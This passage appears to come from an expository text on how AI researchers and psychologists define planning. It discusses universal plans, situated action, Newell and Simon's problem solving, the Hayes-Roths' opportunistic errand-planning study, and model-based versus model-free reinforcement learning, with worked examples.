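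*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans in a different way, treating them as a store of ready-made reactions that takes up space but saves time when the agent has to act. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) adds that variables can make such plans smaller by many orders of magnitude. For example, one rule about "any block on top of the one you need" replaces a separate rule for each block.

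A later result supports a more careful version of Ginsberg's pessimism. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, define three kinds of completeness for universal plans. They prove that a plan whose size and running time grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size cannot in general have even the weakest kind, unless a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is false. Particular tasks can still have compact policies, as Blockhead's does, but we have no reason to expect one for every planning problem.

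### Whether a table of reactions is a plan

Schoppers has good reason to call the table a plan, since a universal plan compactly represents every classical plan for the goal. Anyone who knows how the actions work can pick a starting state, follow the table and read off a sequence of actions. A planner can also produce the table from the same kind of action descriptions a classical planner uses.

Agre and Chapman disagree with this use of the word. They call "reactive planning" a contradiction in terms, and complain that many people use "planning" to mean no more than acting sensibly. Some "reactive planning" systems do not try to anticipate the future. A table may not even mention a goal. For example, the entry "at the shut bridge, return to the depot" in the courier's policy mentions neither the customer nor the ring road.

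The disagreement shrinks once we separate the table from the work that produced it. If someone calculates the courier's policy with the Bellman equation, the policy is a product of planning and a plan as recipe, with an entry for each situation. The same entries could come from habit. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, draws a related distinction between tables that specify an action in every situation and tables that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning.

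Agre and Chapman's own program, Pengi, shows how much a program can do without a plan. It plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. Suppose no cube is in line with a bee, but one would stop in line if the penguin kicked it against another cube. A planner would produce four steps: go to the cube, kick it, go to its other side, and kick it again. Pengi may take the same four steps without having listed them. It looks for arrangements on the screen that suggest a useful action, and looks again after each action. A plan-following program makes the last kick because it has reached step four, whereas Pengi makes it because a cube is now in line with a bee. Agre and Chapman admit that Pengi also does silly things in situations they had not wired it for, and that a harder game might require it to consult a plan.

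### Plans as resources for action

Agre and Chapman argue that consulting a plan is different from executing one. Agre gave three people a single sentence of directions from his flat in Boston to the subway station, about three blocks away. The directions left out a detour round a fence and a road crossing, and they named a street that had no sign near the junction. All three still found the station. The directions worked because the walkers could see the streets and knew how to use directions, so the plan had to mention only what they could not work out for themselves.

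People sometimes follow an instruction by first doing something else. In videotapes of pairs playing arcade games, one player would shout "Turn left!" and the other would first turn right to shoot a monster that would otherwise have attacked from behind. Both players took this as following the instruction. A program that executed "turn left" literally would have lost the game.

Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, had reached a similar view through anthropology. She contrasts European navigators with those from Truk, in Micronesia. The European navigator charts a course, tries to stay on it, and changes the plan before responding to anything unexpected. The Trukese navigator sets off towards an island, steers by the wind, waves and stars as they come, and can point to the island at any moment but cannot describe the course. In effect, the European replans, while the Trukese navigator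 does something closer to following an unwritten policy. Suchman argues that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese voyage, even when there is a plan. She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can also look at the terrain itself.

Her main evidence comes from people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system asked users what job they wanted to do, chose a plan for it, and inferred their progress from changes in the machine. In one session, two users wanted two-sided copies of a bound document, for which they first had to make an unbound master copy. They made it, found the pages of their final copies in the wrong order, and started the job again with the master. Since they had not changed the description of the job, the machine told them to copy the bound document again. One of them opened and closed part of the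 copier, hoping it would "think we're done", but the same instructions came back. The machine could detect a raised cover, but not that the users had already made the master copy.

The case shows the danger of inferring people's intentions from a plan and a few sensor signals. It is weaker evidence about what plans do for the people who make them, and planning researchers have objected on that point. In the 1987 book that grew out of her report, Suchman gives the example of a canoeist who plans a course down some rapids but, once in the water, abandons the plan and relies on skill. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, reply that a canoeist who expects to abandon the plan would be foolish to set off. They say most plans are strategies for choosing each action based on current information, not fixed sequences, and a good plan for the rapids includes ways to recover from going off course.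 They also note that Suchman partly concedes the point, since she accepts that the plan may determine where the canoeist starts.

If strategies count as plans, much of Suchman's criticism applies only to open-loop plans, and few planning researchers would recommend those for paddling a river. But a strategy also has to be applied to the situation at hand. The rule "if the current pulls you left, paddle right" helps only someone who can feel which way the current is pulling. Suchman, like Agre and Chapman, thinks that using a plan intelligently consists mostly of this interpretation, and that a theory of plans leaves it unexplained. Vera and Simon agree that the interpretation is complex, but hold that the mind does it by turning sensory input into simple internal symbols, such as "the road curves to the left", which can trigger a stored rule.

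## Planning in Newell and Simon's theory of problem solving

Simon's view that the mind works on simple internal symbols came from a theory of problem solving that he and Allen Newell began to develop in the mid-1950s. They wrote some of the first AI programs while developing it, and classical AI adopted much of their mathematics. But Newell and Simon were trying to explain how people think, and they used "planning" for only one of the methods they found.

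Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, argue that an explanation of problem solving should predict how a person will perform on a given task and identify the processes behind the performance. Their first program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in symbolic logic. This showed that a machine that only reads, writes, stores, erases and compares symbols can do something that takes thought in people, but not that people do it the same way. Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, illustrate the difference between predicting a result and knowing how it is produced with a conjuring trick, where a spectator can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat without knowing how it got there.

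### Problem spaces

According to the theory, a person faced with a puzzle represents it as a problem space, a set of possible states of knowledge to search. A state of knowledge is what the person knows about the problem at a given moment and can recall in a fraction of a second. Operators are the steps that lead from one state to another. The search ends when the person reaches a state that includes the answer.

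A problem space has states, operators and a goal, like a planning problem in classical AI, but it is a claim about how a particular person represents a task. A classical description is wrong if the world doesn't behave as it specifies, for example if the courier's map shows a road that doesn't exist. A problem space is wrong if the person represents the task differently, even if searching the space would lead to the right answer. Simon and Newell therefore distinguish a particular solver's problem space from the task environment, which is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it.

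Two people can have very different problem spaces for the same task. Suppose a tennis club with 109 players wants to organise a knockout tournament with as few matches as possible. Someone who thinks about all the possible draws has far too many to search, but someone who thinks about how many players are left after each match doesn't need to search, because every match removes one player, so any draw takes 108 matches. An engineer can choose the better representation, but a psychologist has to find out which one the person is using.

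The same aim led Newell and Simon to exclude from their programs any processes that people are known to be incapable of, such as very rapid arithmetic. Such processes might have made a program better at proving theorems, but would have made it less accurate as a theory of how people solve problems.

Critics complained that the theory explains behaviour only once someone has postulated a problem space, and leaves out how people arrive at one. Simon and Newell admitted they had only fragmentary answers. They rejected the stronger claim that the real problem solving is over once a person has chosen a problem space. If that were true, anyone who had solved one chess problem would find the next one trivial, because both use the same space.

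### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

In means-ends analysis, a problem solver chooses an action because it reduces a difference between the present situation and the goal. Suppose a courier's parcel is at the depot and should be at the customer's house. The difference is in location, which driving can change. But the van has a flat tyre, so the courier can't drive yet. Fixing the van becomes a subgoal, which the courier achieves by changing the tyre. The courier then returns to the original goal and drives off.

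The General Problem Solver, which Newell, Shaw and Simon developed from 1957, keeps its general procedure separate from the facts about any particular task. For each task it needs a set of operators and a table showing which operators reduce which kinds of difference between the current state and the goal.

Many of its test problems came from logic. The program received a starting formula, a target formula and some rules for rewriting formulas, and had to turn the first formula into the second. In these formulas, "·" means "and", "∨" means "or", "⊃" means "if … then", and "¬" means "not". In one small problem, the starting formula is R · (¬P ⊃ Q), or "R, and if not P then Q". The target is (Q ∨ P) · R, or "Q or P, and R".

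1. The program compares the two formulas and finds that R is on the wrong side of the "and". Its table lists a rule for swapping the two sides. The result is (¬P ⊃ Q) · R.
2. It compares again. The left part contains "if … then" where the target has "or". The program selects a rule that can change an "or" into an "and" and back, but this rule doesn't apply to an "if … then". It therefore sets a subgoal of getting the left part into a form that the rule accepts.
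3. To achieve this subgoal, the program would have to get rid of the "if … then", which is what it was trying to do in the first place. It rejects the subgoal as no easier than the goal it was meant to serve.
4. It selects another rule, which turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". This rule applies at once and gives (P ∨ Q) · R.
5. Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. The program swaps them, compares the result with the target and finds that they are identical.

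*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces the program's record of this run, which lists 16 goals for a proof that takes three rewriting steps. Most of the goals are to compare formulas, choose rules or check whether a rule applies. The test in step 3 keeps the program from creating the same task over and over.

STRIPS later used the same strategy for its robot, and its makers called that planning. Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, also counts means-ends programs such as STRIPS as planners, because he defines planning as deciding on a course of action before acting. Newell, Shaw and Simon, however, count all five steps above, and most of what the General Problem Solver does, as ordinary problem solving rather than planning.

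### Planning by solving a simpler problem first

Newell, Shaw and Simon used "planning" to mean solving a simplified version of a problem and using the solution as a guide to the full one, which is the early sense that Nilsson remembered. Their program could use this method in addition to means-ends analysis.

In the logic problems, according to Cohen, the program replaced all the connectives ("and", "or" and so on) with a single abstract symbol. In a harder problem, the starting formula is (R ⊃ ¬P) · (¬R ⊃ Q) and the target is ¬(¬Q · P). If we ignore the connectives, and also the negations and the order of the letters, the start becomes (RP)(RQ) and the target becomes (PQ). The program can then leave out rules that change only a connective, a negation or the order, because they no longer have any effect.

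Two of the remaining rules are enough to solve the simplified problem. One takes a single part out of a formula that joins two parts, and the other chains together two parts that share a letter. The solution has three steps: taking out RP, taking out RQ, and chaining them through R to get PQ. The program still has to make each step work in the full problem.

| Step in the simplified solution | Work in the full problem |
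|---|---|
| Take out RP | Take out R ⊃ ¬P |
| Take out RQ | Take out ¬R ⊃ Q |
| Chain them through R | Rewrite R ⊃ ¬P as P ⊃ ¬R, so that it ends where the other part begins, then chain the two to get P ⊃ Q |
| None, since PQ is already the target | Rewrite P ⊃ Q as ¬P ∨ Q, swap the sides to get Q ∨ ¬P, and rewrite that as ¬(¬Q · P) |

Means-ends analysis can fill in these details, because each gap is a small problem with its own start and goal. Dividing the problem this way can greatly reduce the search. If a solution takes 20 steps and there are ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences for a blind search to cover. If a simplified solution supplies four correct, evenly spaced intermediate points, five searches of four steps each are enough, with 10⁴ sequences per search and 50,000 in all.

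The method can also produce an outline that does not work. In the full problem, the program can derive P from "P and Q" but not from "P or Q". The simplified version omits the difference between "and" and "or", so its solution may include a step that is impossible in the full problem. Planning in this sense fails when the program cannot fill in the outline, and the program then has to look for a different outline or do without one. Such a plan is only a guide to finding a solution, whereas a classical plan is a complete solution.

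Simon and Newell often saw people do something similar on the logic problems, ignoring the connectives for a while and concentrating on features they thought essential. But the program kept its simplified problem separate from the full one, while people moved back and forth between abstract and concrete formulas without treating them as two problems. Later studies of people planning a day's errands found even less orderly behaviour.

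AI researchers developed the method further. Cohen describes ABSTRIPS, an extension of STRIPS that simplifies a problem by setting aside the less critical subgoals instead of ignoring distinctions between symbols. A first plan for buying a piano might be to locate a piano, get the money and buy it. ABSTRIPS adds driving to the shop later, because it treats a subgoal as a detail if it is sure to be achievable once the critical ones have been achieved.

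### Evidence from people thinking aloud

Newell and Simon tested their theory by asking people to think aloud while working on a problem. The researchers used the transcript, called a protocol, to infer the person's problem space and strategy, wrote a program that followed the strategy, and compared the program's trace with the protocol line by line.

In 1961 Newell and Simon published a student's protocol on the harder logic problem above next to a trace from the General Problem Solver. The student and the program both used means-ends analysis with a subgoal: they tried to remove the "if … then"s, then considered a rule that almost applied, found that a negation blocked it, and set about changing the negation. But the student rewrote both halves of the formula at once, while the program handled one at a time. Later the student went back and wished he had rewritten only one half, and nothing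 in the program corresponded to this.

Another test used a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D = 5

There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, and trying them all at five a minute would take about 50 days without a break. Many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less. They also fill in the letters in roughly the same order, beginning with T, E and R. They start with the columns that leave the fewest possibilities. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and 1 is carried. In the column where O + E gives O, E must be 0 or 9, and 0 is taken, so E is 9. People who work this way can find six letters without guessing, and then have only to match N, B and O with 6, 3 and 2.

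Simon and Newell take the shared order as evidence that people work on one thing at a time and have little short-term memory, since the strategy suits a solver with those limits. But the strategy would also suit a solver with a perfect memory, which weakens the evidence. Simon and Newell themselves say that when people adapt well to a task, their behaviour mostly reflects the task, and that researchers learn about the mind mainly when the task strains it.

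Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know what influenced their thinking. They discussed an older experiment in which people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. The solution was to set one swinging like a pendulum, and many people found it soon after the experimenter brushed against a cord and made it swing. Most of them did not mention this hint when they explained how they had got the idea. Anders Ericsson and Simon replied that saying a thought aloud as it occurs, unlike explaining it afterwards, requires no theory of its causes. This is a good defence of protocols as a record of what people attend to, but protocols can't record processes that people never notice, such as the one through which the hint worked.

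Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, add that the protocols were too coarse to reveal much about the limits of memory. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, says one reason researchers gave up the method was that it lacked a systematic way to aggregate data. He also argues that Newell and Simon's search for general problem-solving strategies failed.

### Limited memory and good-enough solutions

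According to Simon and Newell, a person can hold about seven symbols in short-term memory and needs five or ten seconds to store a new one in long-term memory. Someone thinking aloud gets through only about ten states of knowledge a minute. With these limits, a person can't practically search all of a space with even a few thousand states.

Chess provides better evidence of these limits than the letter puzzle does. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess players follow one line of moves until they reach a position they can judge, then return to the actual position on the board and start on another line. A program can instead keep a list of all the positions it has examined and always continue from the most promising one, much as A* does. Simon helped write a program that searched for checkmates this way, and its method seemed considerably more efficient than the players'. The rules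 of chess allow people to search the same way, but they would have to spend a long time memorising positions.

Means-ends analysis also burdens memory, because a solver working on a subgoal has to remember the goal it serves. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move the largest of five discs, the player must first clear away the second largest, which requires clearing away the third largest, and so on. When the player makes the first move, with the smallest disc, he or she already has four other goals to remember. The five-disc puzzle has only 243 arrangements, but most people find it very difficult.

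Many psychological models assumed that people could always retrieve suspended goals, and stored them in a stack, where only the most recently added goal is accessible. Altmann and Trafton consider this an early simplification that later researchers mistook for a finding. In their model, goals are ordinary memories that fade and interfere with one another. A person can return to a suspended goal only with the help of a cue that was present when they set it aside and is present again when they need it. The model reproduces the times and errors of people solving the Tower of Hanoi.

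A solver with these limits also needs a way to decide when to stop searching. In the 1950s Simon proposed that people usually "satisfice", accepting the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Someone selling a house, for example, may set a price and take the first offer that reaches it. What counts as good enough can change during the search. If no offer comes near the price, the seller lowers it. Classical AI borrowed the word for planning in which any valid plan will do, but in that kind of planning, what counts as valid is fixed in advance. A courier who wants to arrive by noon satisfices in Simon's sense by taking the first route that looks quick enough, and may accept arriving at half past twelve if none does.

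### Plans that control behaviour

The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram drew on Newell, Shaw and Simon's programs in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), but used the term "Plan" much more broadly. Cohen quotes their definition of a Plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism" that can control the order of a sequence of operations, which they compared to a computer program.

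Miller, Galanter and Pribram proposed the test-operate-test-exit unit, or TOTE, as the basic unit of behaviour in place of the reflex, in which a stimulus triggers a response. Their example is hammering a nail. The carpenter tests whether the nail is flush with the wood, hammers if it sticks up, then tests again, and stops when it is flush. Hammering consists of two smaller units, one that lifts the hammer when it is down and one that strikes when it is up. The Plan is hierarchical because these units sit inside the larger one, which could in turn be part of a Plan for building a shed.

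Cohen points out that "hierarchical" has two meanings here. Nearly all plans are hierarchical in the sense that larger goals contain smaller ones, as in the hammering example. The General Problem Solver's planning method is hierarchical in a different way, because it represents the whole problem first in outline and then in detail, which hammering a nail does not require.

Miller, Galanter and Pribram meant their definition to cover habits and even instincts. They regarded a habit as a Plan that a person once followed deliberately and now follows automatically. A courier who has driven the same route for ten years still has a Plan, because the drive has stages in a set order and the courier checks for each turning. The *Sphex* wasp also has a Plan if inspecting the burrow is one stage in a sequence that its nervous system controls.

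Classical AI would call the carpenter's hammering planned only if someone had worked out the sequence of blows from a description of the situation, the goal and the available actions. The carpenter doesn't predict what each blow will do or decide in advance how many to strike. The rule "if the nail sticks up, hit it" is a policy for a very small problem, and it works by feedback, without foresight.

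By the 1960 definition, the General Problem Solver follows a Plan whenever it runs, whether or not it uses the method that Newell, Shaw and Simon called planning, because its program controls the order of its operations. The definition is useful for asking how behaviour is organised, but it does not distinguish someone who has thought ahead from someone who has not. The 1960 book also gave little account of how people keep track of their goals. Altmann and Trafton note that its account of hierarchical control used no human data that might have shown the limits of memory, and that it assumed all the relevant goals are available at once. A person giving money to a beggar, for example, would be guided simultaneously by the goals of helping the beggar and being a good citizen.

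## Top-down and opportunistic planning in people

Miller, Galanter and Pribram explained how a Plan controls behaviour but said little about how people make one. By the late 1970s, psychologists and AI researchers had two answers. One was that people plan top-down, settling an outline and then working out each part. The other was that they plan opportunistically, working on whichever part looks most promising at the moment, so they may decide a detail before they have an outline, or change the outline because of a detail.

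### Settling the outline first

The top-down answer owed much to computer programs. Cohen explains its appeal with two bad plans for dinner. One includes unfolding the napkin and finding matches for the candles, which nobody needs to settle in advance. The other, to sit down somewhere and have food, is too vague to act on. A hierarchical planner starts with a complete but vague plan and refines it until the agent can carry out every step.

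The General Problem Solver made its outlines by ignoring distinctions between symbols. Sacerdoti's NOAH used abstract actions instead, with procedures for expanding them into more detailed ones. Cohen gives the example of making coffee:

- Make coffee
  - Boil the water
  - Grind the coffee
  - Put the coffee in the filter
  - Pour the water through it

The four steps are not yet in a fixed order, since NOAH is a partial-order planner.

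After NOAH expands the whole plan by one level, it runs checks called critics before expanding the plan further. One critic puts steps in an order that keeps them from undoing each other's work, as in the three-block problem. Another removes duplicate steps.

NOAH was designed to guide people through assembly work, and the levels let it match its instructions to a person's skill. It could tell a trained engineer to bolt a bracket to a frame, and give a novice the separate steps. *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*, Sacerdoti's account of the system, adds that NOAH could continue planning from any point if an unexpected event upset the plan.

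Later researchers developed the idea into hierarchical task networks, which contain tasks and constraints on their order. Primitive tasks are actions the agent can carry out directly. Each compound task has one or more methods for breaking it into smaller tasks. Delivering a parcel, for example, might break down into loading the van, crossing the river and handing the parcel over, with one method for crossing by the bridge and another for taking the ring road. The planner replaces compound tasks until only primitive ones remain, and tries another method if one fails. Unlike in classical planning, a plan counts as a solution only if the methods can produce it. If no method includes the ferry, the planner will never produce a plan that uses it, even if the ferry would get the parcel to the customer.

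As a theory of how people think, the top-down view predicts that nobody works on a detail before settling its place in the outline, which researchers can test. *Cognitive Processes in Planning* (Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, 1978) distinguishes two versions of the view, both of which make this prediction. In one, a person completes the plan at each level of detail before starting on the next. In the other, the person has to complete only the top level first, and can then work out one part in full before turning to another.

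### A day's errands

Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, then at the Rand Corporation, asked people to think aloud while planning an imaginary day in a town. The planners knew the town's map well and had it in front of them. The day starts at a health club at 11:00, and the planner must collect a car from a garage by 5:30. The planner would also like to see a film, at 1:00, 3:00 or 5:00, and has ten other errands, such as buying vegetables, picking up medicine for the dog and meeting a friend for lunch. The researchers thought this was more than anyone could reasonably fit in, so planners had to choose which errands to do, when to do them and how to get there. Five people worked on six versions of the task and produced 30 protocols.

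The report prints one protocol in full, from a college graduate. He first sorts the errands into primary and secondary ones. Then, with no plan for the day as a whole, he asks which errand is closest to the health club and goes down the list, finding each place on the map. The appliance store is a few blocks away and the vet isn't too far, but the watch repair shop is across town. While doing this, he says it would be best to head southeast, because there are "a million things I want to do in that part of town", and so his search for the next stop gives him an outline for the day.

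He revises it almost at once. One of the places in the southeast is a cinema, but there is another cinema near the garage, so he decides to end the day with the film and then fetch the car. He now has a starting point and the last two stops, with nothing definite in between.

The outline changes again when the experimenter points out that the man has missed a restaurant and a flower shop close by. He divides the errands into a northwest group and a southeast group, and starts to plan the first in detail. But when he imagines carrying groceries around all day, he realises that they will rot, moves that errand to the end and goes back to his original outline. The experimenter prompted the two-group outline, so it is weaker evidence than the decision to head southeast, but the man gave it up without prompting.

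Later details change what he sets out to do as well as how he does it. A short cut through a department store brings him out near the newsstand, so he decides to buy a gardening magazine, which he had classed as secondary. He then notices that the outline leaves out the appliance store, far to the north. Going there takes him past the pet shop, where he adds a toy for the dog. He eventually reaches the southeast by planning one errand after another rather than by filling in his outline.

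### Specialists and a shared blackboard

To explain these jumps, the Hayes-Roths adapted the design of Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech. Their model divides planning among many "specialists", each a rule with a condition and an action. Specialists communicate indirectly, by recording their decisions in a shared store called the blackboard, where any decision can trigger other specialists. When several are ready to act, the model selects one, records its decision and repeats the process until the plan is complete and good enough.

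The blackboard holds five kinds of decision:

| Kind of decision | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-plan | How to approach the problem | Treat the errands as a scheduling problem |
| Plan abstraction | What sort of actions would be useful | Organise the day around a group of nearby errands |
| Knowledge base | Which facts bear on the plan | The vet is the closest errand to the health club |
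| Plan | What to do | Go from the health club to the vet |
| Executive | What to think about next | Decide what to do before deciding how |

Each kind of decision also has levels of abstraction. Decisions about the plan itself have four levels: which errands to do, the general route, the order of the errands, and the streets to take between them. A top-down planner would go through them in that order. The man with the map goes up a level when he stops looking for the closest errand and decides to head southeast.

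In the Hayes-Roths' reconstruction of that moment, the decision to make the closest errand the next one triggers a specialist that compares distances. Its results trigger a second specialist, which detects a group of errands in the southeast. A third suggests organising the day around this group, and a fourth records the new outline.

Much of this is inference, since the man mentions the distances and the conclusion but not the steps between them. In the reconstruction, he notices a cinema, the watch repair shop and a bookshop. When he explains himself a moment later, he names a grocery, the watch repair shop, a cinema and a luxury apartment he might look at, but no bookshop.

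### Testing the model

*Modeling Planning as an Incremental, Opportunistic Process* (Hayes-Roth, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1979) describes a computer simulation of the model. In *A Cognitive Science Approach To Improving Planning* (1981), Barbara Hayes-Roth reports that the simulation had about fifty specialists, produced plans and protocols "similar" to people's, and varied its strategy as people do. She takes this to show that the model is sufficient to account for human planning. But her summary gives no measure of the similarity and no comparison with a top-down program. A program with fifty specialists, written by researchers who had already studied people's protocols, could well produce similar protocols even if people's minds work differently.

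The protocols are better evidence than the simulation. If the top-down view is a claim about all planning, one person who works out details before having an outline refutes it, and the printed protocol contains a clear case. The Hayes-Roths say that most of the other 29 protocols shared its general characteristics. But five people are too few to show how common opportunistic planning is, and the researchers chose this protocol because it illustrated their points well. The task may also encourage opportunism, since anyone who looks for one shop on a map will see its neighbours. Even the man in the printed protocol begins by sorting the errands by importance, which is a decision about the whole day.

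### When people use an outline

People seem to plan dinner menus from the top down. The Hayes-Roths cite a 1977 study by Byrne in which people appeared to choose a type of dinner first, such as a Chinese or a Christmas dinner, then the courses, the dish for each course, and what to serve with it. The Hayes-Roths suggest that practised planners may work this way on familiar, constrained problems because they already know a reliable outline. Some AI programs also start from a known outline. Cohen describes one that retrieves a stored outline of a genetics experiment and fills in the steps.

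Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because most people have plenty of experience with errands too. The Hayes-Roths attribute the difference to the greater complexity of the errand task. How much the outline depends on the details may also matter. A cook can settle on a Christmas dinner without first choosing the sauce, but whether heading southeast makes sense depends on where the individual shops are.

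Experts don't always work from an outline either. The Hayes-Roths quote a case study by Feitelson and Stefik, who followed an expert molecular geneticist through an experiment. The geneticist changed plans in response to events far more than the researchers had expected, and sometimes made an extra observation just because the equipment was already set up. Stefik nevertheless used a top-down method in a later program for planning genetics experiments. As Cohen describes it, the program starts with abstract steps and only later chooses particular bacteria and drugs.

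Caroline Hayes found in *Observing Machinists' Planning Methods* that when expert machinists plan how to make a part, they first look for ways in which the goals interfere with each other, then construct a plan that avoids the conflicts. Novices don't do this. The study drew on 26 protocols and on two machinists with more than 15 years' experience. The experts' method fits neither the top-down nor the opportunistic description well, because it is systematic but looks for clashes between particular goals before there is a plan to refine.

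Opportunistic planners can also differ in how much they use outlines. Barbara Hayes-Roth reports a comparison of a small group of people whose plans varied in quality, judged by criteria such as efficiency and realistic timing. The better planners shifted their attention more often between different kinds of decision and different parts of the day. They also gave more thought to the outline, making decisions at various levels of abstraction, while the poorer planners made mostly low-level ones.

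Top-down planning may require less memory, because the planner can concentrate on one area at a time, but an outline fixed at the start limits the plans that can follow. Opportunistic planning can lead to solutions that a fixed outline would have hidden, but it takes longer, and the planner has to keep track of several unfinished parts. A slip in the printed protocol may be an example of this difficulty: the man reaches the florist at 11:05 and allows ten minutes there, but leaves at 11:10.

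Hayes-Roth also found that people could handle one or two fixed times but did worse as the number grew, especially with appointments late in the day. Most seemed not to know the strategy of building the plan around fixed times. They also tended to underestimate how long their errands would take, partly because they estimated each errand as a whole and overlooked some of its parts.

Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth conclude that top-down planning is one strategy available within their model. Someone who decides to outline a plan and then refine it will go through the levels in order, but may work differently on another problem. They cite studies of problem solving in fields such as physics that suggest experts adapt in this way, working forward from the given facts on some problems and using means-ends analysis on others.

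This is a plausible reading of the evidence, but it makes the general model hard to test, because top-down and opportunistic protocols fit it equally well. More specific claims are easier to test. For example, the suggested role of familiarity would be in doubt if practice on one kind of problem did not make people's planning more orderly.

### Planning without a complete outline

The Hayes-Roths define planning as "the predetermination of a course of action aimed at achieving a goal". The man with the map meets this definition because he decides where to go, when, and by which streets before setting out. A definition that required a complete outline before any details would exclude him, along with much of what people ordinarily call planning. Starting from an outline is therefore only one way to plan.

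Participants in the errand study never ran the errands, so it doesn't show that someone can plan without having a complete plan before acting. The Hayes-Roths also separate planning, which in their model ends only when the plan is complete, from "control", in which a person monitors a plan and alters it while carrying it out. The geneticist is a better example, having changed plans after the experiment had begun. Those changes can be called control under the Hayes-Roths' distinction, but the Hayes-Roths themselves suggest that control uses the same blackboard as planning, with real events in place of imagined ones. If so, it is hard to see why the same decision should count as planning when the geneticist makes it at a desk but not in the laboratory.

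Opportunistic planning also differs from classical planning in its inputs and in what counts as failure. A classical planner receives a fixed goal, but the man with the map adds errands as he notices that they are on his way. When he finds he has an hour to fill before the film, he drops his rule about leaving the groceries until last, reasoning that vegetables don't perish like ice cream. It would be a mistake to judge his schedule only by the goal and rules he started with, because he changed the problem as he planned.

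The finished schedule also would not show how he made it. The Hayes-Roths point out that one can always interpret a sequence of actions as a hierarchy. Someone who saw only the final list might group several of the afternoon stops under "errands in the southeast" and assume that he had filled in an outline, although he had added them one at a time.

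## Planning as simulation with an environment model

The man with the errands put off buying his groceries because he had predicted the result of buying them early. Researchers in reinforcement learning and many psychologists define planning by such predictions.

### Two definitions

Reinforcement learning researchers usually follow Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who define planning as any computation that uses an environment model to produce or improve a policy. An environment model is anything an agent can use to predict the results of its actions, including rewards. It may give every possible result with its probability, or only one possible result at a time. Generating single results is often easier. For example, a program that simulates rolling twelve dice and adds them up is easier to write than one that calculates the probability of every total.

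Psychologists often define planning more narrowly. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) define it as mentally simulating the outcomes of different courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value.

Neither definition requires a goal state. The agent tries to get as much reward as it can, and a goal is the special case in which reward comes only from reaching certain states. A courier who wants good tips and short hours has no final state to reach, but can still compare the tips and hours that different routes would bring. The output can be a sequence of actions, a whole policy or just the next action. Sutton and Barto's definition also counts a computation as planning if it makes a bad policy only slightly better, whereas a classical planner fails if its plan is almost valid.

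Classical planners fit Sutton and Barto's definition, because a list of actions with preconditions and effects is an environment model. Under this definition, working out that the rule "put everything on the table, then build" always succeeds is planning. Applying the rule is not, because it involves neither consulting an environment model nor improving a policy.

The psychologists' definition adds that the computation must be a simulation and must lead to a decision. Taken literally, it excludes a courier who works out a policy on Sunday night for situations that may never arise. It also seems to exclude people who satisfice, because they accept the first option that is good enough. But most of the research Kuperwajs and colleagues review is about people who consider only some of their options, so "highest" is best read as the highest among the options the person considered.

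### A change in the reward

A model-based agent chooses actions by computing with an environment model. A model-free agent relies on stored values, which rise or fall with the rewards it receives. In Q-learning, a common model-free method, the agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

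Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus the value of the best action in the new state.

Suppose a courier can leave the depot by the north road, which leads to a bakery, or by the south road, which leads to a café. The bakery tips £4 and the café £3, so after many trips the courier values the north road at 4 and the south road at 3. Then a colleague gives the courier a lift to the bakery with a parcel, and the tip is only £1.

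A model-based courier takes the south road the next morning because its environment model predicts that the north road leads to the bakery and that the bakery now pays £1, which is less than £3.

A model-free courier still values the north road at 4, because the courier did not choose that road on the day of the bad tip. If α is ½ and γ is 1, the values change as follows, while the south road stays at 3:

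| | Value of taking the north road | Value of handing over a parcel at the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bad tip | 4 | 4 |
| After the bad tip | 4 | 2.5 |
| After one more trip north | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| After two more trips north | 2.5 | 1.375 |

The model-free courier makes two more disappointing trips and switches to the south road on the third morning.

Psychologists have run a similar test on animals. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea until those rats refused to eat the pellets. When the lever was returned but no longer delivered pellets, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although they had never felt sick after pressing it. Adams later found that rats that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed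 much less after the injections, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing, apparently out of habit.

Most researchers accept that the less practised rats predicted what pressing the lever would bring, though some psychologists explain the result differently. Even if the rats did predict it, they had to look only one step ahead.

### Planning at the moment of decision and in the background

An agent can start planning when it has to choose an action. A chess program, for example, searches ahead from the position on the board, makes a move, and usually discards the results. An agent can also plan in the background, using its environment model to improve its stored values for many states before it reaches them. It can then act quickly when there is no time to search.

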